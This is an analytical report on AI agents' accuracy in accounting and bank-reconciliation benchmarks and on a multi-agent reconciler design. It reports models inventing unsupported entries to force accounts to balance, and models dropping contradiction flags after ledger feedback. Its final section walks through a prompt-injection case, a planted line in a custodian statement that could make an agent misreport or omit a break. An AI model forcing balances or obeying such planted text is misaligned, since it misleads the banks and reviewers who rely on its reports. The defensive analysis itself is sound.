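Passing is also a strict standard, because an agent must meet every criterion. An agent with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of 14 criteria, independently, would pass less than half the time, and some criteria are trivial. In a sample task from Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the agent gets credit for reporting that each of two balances is $0.00, but fails a third criterion that asks for the difference between them, which is also $0.00, though this omission wouldn't cost a company any money. The main score can be too lenient, because it counts every criterion equally and an agent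 can get credit for many minor ones while missing the error that matters.

Accountants did much better than the agents in the only available comparison. As a quality check, people who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them using only the request and the company's files. Their answers differed from the reference solution on one task, and on 3 of 276 criteria. The sample is small, and Benchek and colleagues do not report how long people took. Still, the result suggests that the tasks are fair and that a careful accountant would pass most of them.

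### Scores since July

Newer models score higher. In November 2026 the leaders on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* were Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4. The margins of error are almost five points either way, so the three are effectively tied. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the five models shown, so it either scored below the fifth-placed model's 67.1 percent or was not tested. On Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon share first place at 65 points.

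Mercor changed the test between the 56.4 and 71.5 percent scores, so the rise cannot all be attributed to progress. The test now has 100 tasks instead of 160, and the score averages four runs instead of three. The grading model also penalizes answers that hedge between several possibilities. Mercor still concludes that frontier agents cannot reliably close the books, because the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

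The penalty for hedging addresses a problem described in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). Models had learned to give several answers to a question with only one right answer. A grader that checks only whether the right answer appears gives credit for such a response. In reconciliation, an agent that says the $1,000 break could be a typing error, a late amendment or a faulty price feed has covered most of the possibilities, but the analyst still has to do all the work of finding the cause.

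Bennett and colleagues' benchmark covers banking, consulting and law rather than bookkeeping, but its results give some reason for optimism about consistency. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3 percent of the tasks on all four runs. Part of the improvement over earlier scores came from clearer tasks, because the team had added the missing conventions to the files. Some of the remaining inconsistency arose because a model searched the company's messages for a convention on one run but not on the next. A bank could address that fault by having ordinary code fetch the amendment queue and the counterparty's messages for every break, so that it doesn't depend on the agent to search for them.

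### Right documents, wrong conclusion

To find out why the best three models failed in July, Benchek and colleagues had a language model sort the failures in 74 of those models' low-scoring runs into categories developed with accountants.

| Type of failure | Number of runs | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53 | Drawing the wrong conclusion from non-numerical facts (22) |
| Gathering information | 10 | Not finding all the relevant sources (6) |
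| Following instructions | 8 | Ignoring a stated requirement (5) |
| Planning and self-correction | 3 | No workable plan (2) |

In the 74 failures, the typical agent found the right documents, often calculated the right intermediate figures, and then used the wrong basis or authority for its conclusion. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In seven of the runs, an agent worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. None of the failures came from misusing a tool or from faulty arithmetic.

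A published reconciliation task shows what such a failure looks like. A law firm pays certain costs on behalf of its clients, and the agent must compare the ledger of those advances with the general ledger and check that the firm has classified its costs correctly. Both ledgers show a balance of zero. Muse Spark 1.1 confirmed that they agree, reconciled several other balances, found a $2,950 labeling mistake, and reported that the general ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense instead of an advance. Both balances were zero partly because that amount was missing from the account.

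The agent had retrieved the attorneys' bills but not the document that authorized the firm to recover the cost. It then took the zero balance to mean that nothing was wrong. It met 11 of the 24 criteria and wrote a report that a busy reviewer might well accept, since most of its statements were true. A fixed check comparing the two ledgers would also have passed it.

### Stricter tools and bigger budgets

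If better controls on tools made agents more accurate, a bank could solve two problems at once. Benchek and colleagues tested this by running eight of the models in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The standard one simply repeats that cycle until the model gives an answer. The stricter one, modeled on Ramp's own, adds several restrictions:

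- It offers the agent only the tools that the task needs.
- It validates the arguments of each call before running it.
- It blocks a call that repeats an earlier one exactly.
- It lets reading tools run in parallel but allows only one write at a time.

The stricter harness raised the share of criteria met by 1.2 percentage points on average. Most of that came from Grok 4.5, which gained 7.5 points; without it, the average gain was 0.3. Only Grok's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 scored slightly lower. The stricter harness also lets an agent delegate smaller jobs to helper agents, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the restrictions.

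Given the list of failures, the small average gain is unsurprising. The best models were not misusing their tools, so better-controlled tools had little to correct. An entry releasing the $15,000, for example, would name a real account, a valid amount and a valid date, so validation would accept it. Writing it separately from other entries would not fix it either, because the agent's mistake was to treat something as permission when it wasn't.

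Restricting an agent's tools can still prevent the loss, because an agent without permission to post entries can only propose them, and someone can reject a proposal based on a misreading. The benchmark cannot measure that benefit, since the grading model receives only the agent's final message and no record of what the agent wrote to the ledger. An agent could score well even if it left errors in the ledger, or score badly without doing any damage. The 1.2 points measure the harness's effect on accuracy, and a bank should not take them as the value of limiting what an agent can access.

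A larger budget helped some models much more than others. With a limit of $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met only 11.8 percent of criteria because it ran out of budget before finishing. With a limit of $50, it met 55.2 percent and spent an average of $32.36 per run. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2 percent with the $1 limit and gained less than five percentage points with the $50 limit, spending only $5.25 per run. However, its runs in the main test took 81 minutes on average, compared with 22 for Claude Fable 5, which would matter to a bank with a cut-off at the end of the afternoon.

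Removing the limit altogether did not help. Three models scored slightly higher with a cap of five million tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) than with no cap, perhaps because a visible limit pushed them to settle on an answer.

Where Benchek and colleagues found a statistically significant link between spending and score within a single budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more. They attribute this to hard tasks, which use up more of the budget and still go wrong. This suggests a simple escalation rule for banks: if an agent has spent far more than usual on a break, a person should probably take it over. Nobody appears to have tested this rule on real breaks, and it would miss errors like the law firm's, where the agent stops early because everything seems to match.

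### From one break to a day's work

These scores don't measure how accurately agents resolve breaks, because an APEX task is much larger than the typical break and its rubric covers many separate points. Suppose that an agent resolves 99 percent of breaks correctly and handles 200 a day. It would make two errors a day on average. If errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 200 right is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so it would resolve at least one break incorrectly on roughly six days out of seven.

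To have a 95 percent chance of an error-free day, the agent would have to handle 99.974 percent of breaks correctly, or make about one error in 3,900. A bank would need tens of thousands of carefully checked cases to establish an error rate that low.

However, errors in reconciliation are often not independent. One faulty price feed can cause dozens of breaks, and an agent that misunderstands the first will probably misunderstand the others. Suppose the 200 breaks fall into 20 groups of ten, each group with its own common cause, and the agent gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The average is still two errors a day, but the errors now come ten at a time.

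| How the errors are related | Expected errors per day | Chance of an error-free day | Average errors on a day that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each break independent | 2 | 13% | 2.3 |
| 20 groups of ten | 2 | 82% | 11 |
| All 200 share one cause | 2 | 99% | 200 |

When errors share a cause, a bank has more days without errors, but its bad days are much worse. A two-week trial may go perfectly and give no information about a day when a whole group fails. A cap on the total value an agent may close in a day, or on the number of closures with the same explanation, protects against such a day better than a tolerance for each break.

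Clustered errors are easier to find by sampling. If a reviewer checks 20 of the 200 breaks at random, there is a 19 percent chance of including at least one of two scattered errors. With ten errors from a common cause, the chance is about 66 percent, and finding one helps the reviewer find the other nine. This assumes the reviewer recognizes an error on sight, which people often fail to do, as Citigroup's mistaken payments showed.

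In the July results, models failed the same tasks on run after run, so two matching answers may contain the same mistake. Repeating the work is therefore a weaker check than it would be if errors were independent, in which case two runs of an agent with 99 percent accuracy would both be wrong on only one break in 10,000. Different models can also make the same mistake, which limits the benefit of using a second one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same kind of incorrect cost variance, taken from the same source. This is a reason not to rely on a critic agent of the kind McKinsey describes, even one that runs on another company's model.

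### Errors that carry into the next month

An agent can also depend on its own earlier work. In 2025 the New York company Penrose tested this with AccountingBench, which used a year of financial records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Models had to close the books month by month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the strongest models were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's balances after the first month.

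The models did worse as the year went on. They carried mistakes forward, so an error in January's closing balance became part of February's opening balance. As discrepancies accumulated, the models also made entries that had no basis in the records in order to force the accounts to balance.

For the $1,000 break, a forced entry would mean moving $1,000 to a miscellaneous account so that the totals agree, without fixing the cause. The 2025 models are out of date, and today's may not do the same. But an agent told to clear differences still has the same incentive, because a false entry clears them as well as a true one. A bank can remove the easiest way to force an entry by barring the agent from miscellaneous and suspense accounts. Another benchmark, FinBalance, tests what models do when they learn that their accounts do not balance.

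APEX-Accounting would not show this kind of decline, because each task starts from the same frozen records. Daily reconciliation at a bank is partly like this, since most breaks are new each morning, but a wrong closure can change the balance that the agent compares the next day.

### Higher scores from software vendors

Companies that sell accounting software have published higher scores. DualEntry, one such company, asks models 101 short questions about a prepared set of accounts and marks each answer right or wrong by a fixed rule. In August, Abaza (2026) reported results for 42 models in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*. Grok 4.5 came first with 84.2 percent, one question ahead of GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, which both scored 83.2 percent.

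The questions are much simpler than Mercor's tasks. In one example from Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, a company pays $450 to Staples, the office-supplies chain, and the model must name the account to use. Only 12 of the 101 questions concern bank reconciliation, according to DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026). DualEntry's engineer Ignacio Brasca told Accounting Today that models good at arithmetic tend to score over 90 percent on those questions. Others fail badly because they invent intermediate steps or leave out deposits that the bank has not yet recorded. Each of the 12 questions is worth more than eight percentage points, so a score of 90 percent means missing about one.

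DualEntry's results have also varied widely over time. An earlier version of its table gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 38.6 percent, but by August the same model scored 80.2 percent, ahead of its successors Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A finished model is unlikely to double its accuracy in a few months, so the questions, the set-up or the handling of failed runs probably changed. Brasca described models that fell to between 30 and 40 percent on creating journal entries, whereas ERP News later reported accuracy above 90 percent on the same category. Each figure may be correct for its model and date, but the results vary too much to support a decision about how much autonomy an agent should have.

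Digits, which sells an automated ledger, reported in *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* (June 2026) that five models had classified transactions more accurately than outsourced accountants. The task was to choose the right category for each of 2,000 payments and receipts from four businesses. The best general model got 81 percent right, or 87 percent with extra context and tools, and Digits' own product got 97.8 percent. The test included 13 general models, according to Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark*, so eight did not beat the accountants.

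*Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digits compared the models with human accountants for an earlier edition in January. Digits hired 12 people, some of them students about to graduate, and divided them into groups of three. They saw only what the models saw: a description, an amount and a list of categories. Unusually for accounting work, they had no receipts, no earlier books and nobody to ask. They chose the expected category 79.1 percent of the time and took about 34 seconds per transaction. On 10.4 percent of transactions, no two members of a group agreed.

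If the June edition used the same baseline, the best model's lead was about two points, or roughly 40 transactions out of 2,000. On this narrow task, models given only a line from a bank statement now guess the category about as well as people do. The disagreement among the accountants suggests that the line often does not contain the answer. A bank analyst investigating a break spends most of the time fetching the documents that Digits withheld. In Digits' later ranking, only some settings of GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash rank above the outsourced accountants, and the larger GPT-6.1 Sol ranks below them.

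Digits and DualEntry each sell a system that wraps around general models or replaces them, so both gain if those models look promising but inadequate by themselves. Mercor and Ramp also have commercial interests, but they have published enough about their method, including a sample company and its tasks, for outsiders to see its weaknesses.

### What company accounts leave out

APEX-Accounting's companies are invented, and none is a bank. Their accountants close the books once a month, with no counterparty waiting to settle the next day. The test is fairly good at representing duplicate postings and wrong account mappings, two of the five common causes of a break between two ledgers. It cannot represent an exchange-rate break, because Benchek and colleagues left out work in more than one currency. It also cannot reproduce an amended trade that is still passing from one system to another,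 because the records don't change while the agent works.

Every task also has one defensible answer that an expert can reach from the files. This makes grading fair, but the $1,000 break may have no such answer until someone calls the counterparty. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification. The remaining tasks therefore reward always reaching a conclusion, but a bank needs to know whether an agent will escalate a case when the evidence is insufficient.

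The benchmark also differs from bank work in that every task contains at least one planted error, whereas most breaks at a bank are harmless. An agent that suspects every break might do well on the benchmark but flood a bank's reviewers with false alarms. One that attributes every break to timing might look accurate at the bank for weeks.

Real files are also messier than invented ones. The benchmark *Finch* draws its 172 workflows from the spreadsheets and emails of Enron, the failed energy company, and several financial institutions. The workflows cover budgeting, trading and asset management, and experts spent more than 700 hours annotating them. Because its files are real, *Finch* more closely resembles a bank's records, although it tests spreadsheet work in general rather than the handling of daily reconciliation breaks.

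A bank's own archive contains better test material than any of these. The bank could give an agent read-only access to last year's breaks as they stood on the morning they appeared, run the agent several times on each break, and compare its answers with what the bank eventually found. Some of the recorded resolutions will be wrong, so cases where the agent disagrees with the record would need the kind of blind review that Panayotov proposes for confirmed cases.

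## FinBalance: what happens when a model is told its accounts do not balance

APEX-Accounting leaves out the cases in which an accountant should stop and report a problem. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that includes them. Six models had to turn bundles of business documents into finished accounts. In about a third of the bundles, the documents contradicted each other, and the right response was to report that instead of producing accounts. The researchers also tried using ordinary code to alert a model when its balance sheet disagreed with its own entries. The models then produced many more correct balance sheets but identified fewer of the contradictions.

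When records disagree, a bank's reconciliation agent has to correct the wrong one, or escalate if it cannot tell which one is wrong.

### The records and their contradictions

Each FinBalance record covers a month, a quarter or a year at an invented small business. The model receives the text of the invoices, bank statements, contracts and payment notices, along with the opening balances and a list of the accounts it may use. The easiest records have about 8 to 12 documents and the hardest 25 to 35. Some documents are unmarked distractors that should produce no entry.

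The model must return journal entries, a closing balance sheet and, if the documents contradict each other, a flag with a code for the kind of contradiction. Each journal entry must record a transaction as equal amounts on two accounts and cite the supporting documents.

Of the 710 records, 480 are clean and 230 contain a planted contradiction, ten for each of 23 kinds. A program plants each contradiction by building a clean record and then altering it. In one example, a customer's invoice charges no sales tax because of an exemption certificate that has expired. The model should raise the flag, give the right code and leave the entries and the balance sheet empty.

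The six models raised the flag in 80 percent of their attempts at these records and also gave the right code in 72 percent. The rate depended heavily on the kind of contradiction.

| Contradiction | Attempts with the right flag and code |
|---|---|
| A bank statement's closing balance conflicts with the activity it lists | 98% |
| The two sides of a transfer between banks disagree | 97% |
| A payment notice allocates cash to invoices in a way that cannot reconcile | 85% |
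| A document uses a different exchange rate from the rate notice | 72% |
| Two documents use the same reference for incompatible transactions | 68% |
| Revenue appears at a different time from the one in the contract schedule | 28% |
| The tax documents do not support a claimed tax recovery | 23% |

The top two rows most resemble a bank's cash reconciliation, and the results there are encouraging, but a fixed check could catch both by simple addition and comparison. An agent would add more in cases like the bottom two, where finding the conflict requires understanding tax or revenue rules, but the models usually failed there.

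### Right entries, wrong total

Tumpati and colleagues score a model's balance sheet in two ways. For the first score, the balance sheet the model reports must match the correct one to the cent in every section. For the second, code applies the model's entries to the opening balances and checks whether the resulting balance sheet is correct.

Suppose a business starts the month with $20,000 in cash, $5,000 owed by customers and $25,000 of equity. During the month, it invoices a customer for $3,000, another customer pays $2,000 of an older invoice, and the business pays $1,200 in rent. The model writes a correct entry for each transaction.

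| | Opening | Replayed from the entries | Reported by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $20,000 | $20,800 | $20,800 |
| Owed by customers | $5,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Current assets | $25,000 | $26,800 | $28,800 |
| Equity | $25,000 | $26,800 | $26,800 |

The model's entry for the $2,000 payment correctly reduces what customers owe, but the model left out that reduction when it added up the balance sheet it reported. The replayed balance sheet includes the reduction and is correct.

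Replay cannot detect a missing entry. If the model overlooked the $3,000 invoice, both versions could show $23,800 of current assets and $23,800 of equity, so they would match and balance even though both were wrong.

### How the six models did

These are the results on the 480 clean records. The last column compares the number of entries each model wrote, correct or not, with the number it should have written.

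| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Gap (points) | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 | 94% |

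Each of the six models reported a correct balance sheet on fewer than half of the records. Four of them scored 26 to 41 points higher on the balance sheets replayed from their entries than on the ones they reported, so they often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet and then reported a different one. Gemini 3 Flash ranks first on replayed balance sheets and GPT-5 ranks third.

Grok-4.3 wrote only 40 percent as many entries as it should have, but its balance sheets often agreed with those incomplete entries, so its small gap is not a sign of quality. A bank that tested only whether an agent's totals matched its entries would have rated Grok-4.3 well above DeepSeek Chat, even though DeepSeek Chat had the right entries more often.

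GPT-5's gap may be small because it was the only one of the six models that Tumpati and colleagues ran with reasoning, which let it work through intermediate steps before answering. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reports a similar difference in tax calculations. Four models that reason step by step came within 10 percent of the correct tax on 89 to 97 percent of ordinary cases, while two that answered directly did so on 18 and 30 percent. In both studies the models also differ in other ways, so neither isolates the effect of reasoning.

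Scores fell steeply as the records got harder. Gemini 3 Flash reported a correct balance sheet on 95 percent of the easiest records and 2 percent of the hardest. Foreign currency, which APEX-Accounting leaves out, was especially difficult. In one record, a manufacturer books a British supplier's invoice at $49,601.24 and later pays $51,422.78 because the exchange rate has moved, so the entries must include a loss of $1,821.54. No model's entries led to the right balance sheet on more than 8 percent of the records with foreign currency, though those records tend to be difficult in other ways too.

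### Correct entries that cite the wrong documents

Tumpati and colleagues examined citations most closely for Gemini 3 Flash, on a smaller set of 143 records. Among entries with the right accounts and amount, 52 percent cited the wrong documents. A stronger instruction to cite carefully lowered that share by only 1.4 points. Removing every irrelevant document lowered it by 26.4 points, which still left about a quarter of these entries with wrong citations.

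The scoring is strict enough that an entry citing the correct invoice plus one unnecessary document counts as wrong. Even experts found citations harder to judge than entries. Two finance professionals who reviewed the same 25 records agreed on whether the entries were correct 96 percent of the time, but agreed on the citations 72 percent of the time.

Even so, the result weakens a safeguard that banks might rely on, the source links that Panayotov recommends. An analyst who is sent to an unrelated contract loses a few minutes finding the right document, but may accept a similar invoice from the same supplier even though it belongs to a different transaction.

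### One round of ledger feedback

The gap between the two measures suggested a remedy. If a model's entries are often better than its totals, code can point out where they differ. Tumpati and colleagues tested this in the following steps:

1. The model returns its entries and its balance sheet.
2. Code replays the entries from the opening balances.
3. The code compares each section of the replayed balance sheet with the one the model reported.
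4. If they differ, the model receives the differences. In the example above, the message would give current assets of $28,800 as submitted and $26,800 as replayed, a difference of $2,000.
5. The model may revise its answer once.

The message does not include the correct answer or identify a faulty entry. The researchers ran the test on three of the models with large gaps, using the set of 143 records (120 clean and 23 with a contradiction). They also gave Gemini 3 Flash a second round. The record counts below are derived from the percentages.

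| Model | Change in correct balance sheets | Change in contradictions identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, one round | +32.5 points (39 of 120 records) | −13 points (3 of 23 records) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, two rounds | +35.8 points (43 records) | −21.7 points (5 records) |
| Qwen 3 235B | +30 to +33 points (36 to 40 records) | −17 points (4 records) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +30 to +33 points (36 to 40 records) | −52 points (12 records) |

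The gains are large and similar for all three models. Prompts that told Gemini 3 Flash to check its own work changed its score by at most 2.5 points. In a set of 45 records where the model's entries were right but its reported balance sheet was wrong, generating three answers and letting code choose among them fixed 13, while one round of feedback fixed 38.

However, the message includes the replayed totals, so a model whose entries are already right can fix its balance sheet by copying them. The gain therefore shows that models can use the message, but not necessarily that it makes them better at adding.

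The losses are less certain because there are only 23 contradictory records. Gemini 3 Flash's loss of three is not statistically significant, although its loss of five after two rounds is. Claude Haiku 4.5's loss of twelve is too large to dismiss. Tumpati and colleagues conclude that the harm is mild for models that are good at detecting contradictions and severe for those that are poor at it, but three models are too few to establish that pattern. Haiku was also not hopeless at detection to begin with, since it must have identified at least 12 of the 23 contradictions without feedback to lose 12.

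### Why feedback might hide a contradiction

A change to the earlier example shows how the harm could arise. Suppose the bank statement lists transactions that lead to a balance of $20,800 but prints a closing balance of $20,300. The model should report the conflict, but suppose it instead writes the same entries as before and copies the printed $20,300 into its balance sheet, which gives current assets of $26,300. The code calculates $26,800 and sends back a difference of −$500.

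The easiest response is to change $26,300 to $26,800. The code then finds no error, but the change also removes the $500 difference, which was the only trace of the contradiction in the model's answer. AccountingBench created a similar incentive, and some models invented entries to force their accounts to balance.

Tumpati and colleagues give much the same explanation. If a model misses a contradiction in its first answer, the message directs it towards reconciling the figures and gives it no reason to reconsider the documents. This explains why contradictions stay hidden, but not, by itself, why the score falls, because records without a flag already counted as failures before the feedback. For the score to fall, the feedback procedure must also have affected records that the model would otherwise have identified correctly.

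That could have happened in several ways. A model may have raised the flag but filled in a balance sheet anyway, received a list of differences, and dropped the flag while correcting them. If the code does not skip flagged answers, even a correct flagged answer could trigger a message, because its empty balance sheet does not match the opening balances. A model may also have kept the flag but changed the code, which the scoring counts as a failure. A certified accountant who reviewed the 23 records confirmed that each contained a real contradiction but thought the assigned code fit three of them only loosely. Tumpati and colleagues have released raw model outputs, so someone could compare the flags before and after each revision.

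The models may also have been reacting to criticism in general. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a chemistry model, when told its answer was wrong, abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. That study compared the criticism with a neutral request to review the answer. The FinBalance test has no such comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of reporting the differences from that of asking again.

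The lack of reasoning is another possible explanation, though the evidence for it is mixed. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) asked small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, without giving a reason, that their answer seemed wrong. Qwen3-4B corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens and 43 percent when the limit was 1,024. But it also abandoned more of its right answers with the higher limit, 14 percent compared with 8 percent. Reasoning might therefore help a model find a contradiction it had missed without stopping it from abandoning one it had already found.

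Research on impossible tasks gives more reason to expect an improvement. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed an essential tool from 1,036 tasks and instructed agents to stop if they could not proceed. GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, wrongly continued in 23.5 percent of cases, and the worst in 73.9 percent. Models consistently had a lower error rate with reasoning turned on. Assigning planning and execution to separate agents also helped, cutting the average rate from 54.6 to 17.5 percent.

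Finally, feedback may make models less willing to raise a flag, whether or not it is justified. If Haiku flagged many clean records and left them empty, that would help explain why it wrote only 53 percent of the expected entries. Feedback that discouraged flags would then both improve its balance sheets and reduce its detection of contradictions. Tumpati and colleagues do not report how often the models flagged clean records, which would be a way to test this idea.

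A similar trade-off appears in software checking. In *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a model judged whether each of 32 programs had a certain property, and could leave cases unresolved. When the model was given raw output from a verification tool, its average number of correct verdicts rose from 12.7 to 22, but wrong verdicts also rose, from 1 to 7. Unresolved cases fell from about 18 to 3.

### Correct totals without the trade-off

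Code can replay the model's entries and use the result as the balance sheet, so a bank does not need the model to add them up. For Gemini 3 Flash, this alone raises the share of correct balance sheets on the clean records from 23.5 to 54.8 percent, about as much as a round of feedback does on the smaller set. Replaying the entries sends the model no message, so it creates no pressure to drop a flag.

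The bank can also check for contradictions separately, before anyone asks whether the totals agree. Sadowski and Chudziak tested this on 108 tax cases with a planted conflict, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately in the same year. When asked to calculate the tax, the four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases declined no more than 15 percent of the contradictory ones. They usually returned the figure they would have given without the conflict. When asked only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions.

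Using the second question as a gate lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most about five percentage points. Sadowski and Chudziak had the gate act only when the model reported a contradiction, because the models already tended to decline when a fact was missing. A bank would have a practical reason to do the same. When asked to check the facts, the models reported missing ones in 80 percent of the ordinary cases, and escalating all of these would give the bank's reviewers too many cases to handle.

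If a bank still wants to send ledger feedback, it can let the agent add flags during a revision but allow only a person to remove them. It could also reword the message to mention that the documents themselves may conflict. There appears to be no published test of either change on FinBalance.

Suppose that one record in 100 is contradictory and that feedback has the effect it had on Haiku. Among 100 records, feedback would repair about 30 balance sheets and cause the model to miss about half a contradiction more than it otherwise would, or one for every 57 repairs. Code could have made most of those repairs at almost no cost, and the missed contradiction might be a payment to the wrong account.

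The check also has to run every time. Models in FinBalance rarely used a calculator or search tool when one was available. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, likewise found that giving agents an optional rules check for Brazilian company accounts did not make them as reliable as the check itself. Even a check that runs may achieve nothing if no action follows when it fails. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes an agent that delivered a financial model even though its sheet of checks showed a $96 billion gap in the balance sheet. A check that could block delivery would have prevented this.

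### What may differ for newer models and real banks

The six models in FinBalance are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and none of them is among the nine that Benchek and colleagues tested in July. In other fields, newer models still benefit from feedback. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), messages from a proof checker raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4 to 79.7 percent, and every model improved. But a proof checker examines each step of the argument, whereas the ledger check only compares a balance sheet with the model's own entries, and both the sheet and the entries can be wrong.

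That weakness matters more as models get better at arithmetic. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to reproduce the entries that seven real organizations had made for cryptocurrency transactions. In each model's best attempt out of three, the amounts were right 97.8 percent of the time, but the account that mattered most was right only 56.3 percent of the time. An entry with the right amount on the wrong account still balances, and replaying it would produce no warning.

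No published study appears to have repeated the feedback test on the newest models, so it is unclear whether they still drop contradictions. The original test gave most models only one revision and included a single example of each kind of contradiction. It also used a fixed set of documents in clean text, with no missing pages and no way to contact anyone. In a bank, the analyst can ask the counterparty which closing balance is right, but has no reason to ask if an agent has already made the two figures agree.

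## Anthropic's ledger reconciler: separating reading from writing

In FinBalance, the same model read the documents, wrote the entries and revised them after feedback. A bank can instead divide these jobs among several agents, so the agent that reads a document cannot change a record. Anthropic, Goldman Sachs's partner on trade accounting, published a template for this in May 2026. The template finds breaks between the general ledger and the subledger, traces their causes and writes an exception report. A controller, the manager responsible for the accuracy of the books, then signs the report.

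The template consists of instructions, configuration files and scripts in Anthropic's public GitHub repository, *financial-services*. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* introduced it and nine other templates as reference architectures, designs for each firm to adapt to its own policies and approval steps.

### Four agents and their permissions

The reconciler reads statements from custodians and counterparties, and a language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Someone who can alter a statement could add a line telling the agent to hide a break or run a command, an attack known as prompt injection. According to *GL Reconciler*, the template's README file, the design keeps such text away from any command line, any tool that can write, and the firm's own systems.

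Four agents split the work. An orchestrator receives the trade date and the asset classes, queries both ledgers and gives the other three their tasks. A reader opens the outside documents and extracts possible breaks. A critic checks each one against the ledgers again, and a resolver puts the confirmed breaks into a report.

| Agent | Opens outside documents | Tools | Access to bank data | Can write |
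|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Yes | Read files, search text | None | No |
| Orchestrator | No | Read, search and list files, call the other agents | Both ledgers, read-only | No |
| Critic | No | Query the ledgers | Both ledgers, read-only | No |
| Resolver | No | Read, write and edit files | None | Only files in an output folder |

The README's table leaves out the critic, so the critic's row here comes from *Architecture*, part of an outside walkthrough that cites the repository's configuration files by line. The walkthrough and the README list the same permissions for the other three agents.

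The separation follows the principle of granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task", from Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs. The hierarchy is also flat. According to *managed agent cookbooks*, the README for all ten templates, the orchestrator can call the three workers, but the workers cannot call other agents. Each extra level would give hostile text another route to the one agent that can write.

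Some of this protection depends on how the bank installs the template. The bank supplies the connections to its two ledgers. A comment in the installation commands marks each connection as read-only, but the comment will not block entries if the connection accepts them. The orchestrator and the resolver also have a general tool for reading files. To be sure that neither opens a custodian's statement, the bank should keep the statements in a folder that only the reader can reach.

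Analysts can also run the template as a plugin on their own computers. *Architecture* describes the plugin as a single Claude session, so reading and writing seem to be separated only in the version that runs on Anthropic's servers. An analyst using the plugin can watch the agent work, but the same session may both read the statement and write the report.

### One statement with a planted instruction

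Suppose both of the bank's ledgers show that it paid $500,000 for 10,000 shares, while the custodian's statement shows $501,000. Someone who wants to exploit the reconciler has added a line of small print to the statement, addressed to any AI system that reads it. The statement passes through the template as follows:

1. The bank's scheduling software starts the orchestrator, which finds $500,000 in both ledgers.
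2. The reader opens the statement, finds $501,000 and returns a possible break. Its answer must be in JSON, a text format with named fields.
3. A script checks the length of each field and the characters in it.
4. The critic queries both ledgers again and confirms or rejects the break.
5. The orchestrator passes the confirmed breaks to the resolver, which writes the report.

Each row of the report gives the two values, a likely cause and a one-line note. Under the instructions in Anthropic's *gl recon*, the largest differences come first and the agents trace the cause of only the "material" ones. The $1,000 break could therefore appear near the bottom with no cause traced.

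The effect of the planted line depends on what it asks for.

| What the planted text asks for | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Post an entry or run a command | Fails | The reader has no tool for either |
| Pass a long argument to the other agents | Fails | The script rejects fields over the length limit |
| Pass on a block of computer code | Mostly fails | The script rejects brackets, quotation marks and most other symbols |
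| Pass on a short sentence | Can succeed | Letters and spaces are valid characters |
| Report $500,000 instead of $501,000 | Can succeed | The false figure is in the correct format |
| Leave the break out | Can succeed | A shorter list is also in the correct format |

The missing permissions are the strongest of these limits because even a reader completely misled by the planted text can do nothing worse than return a wrong answer.

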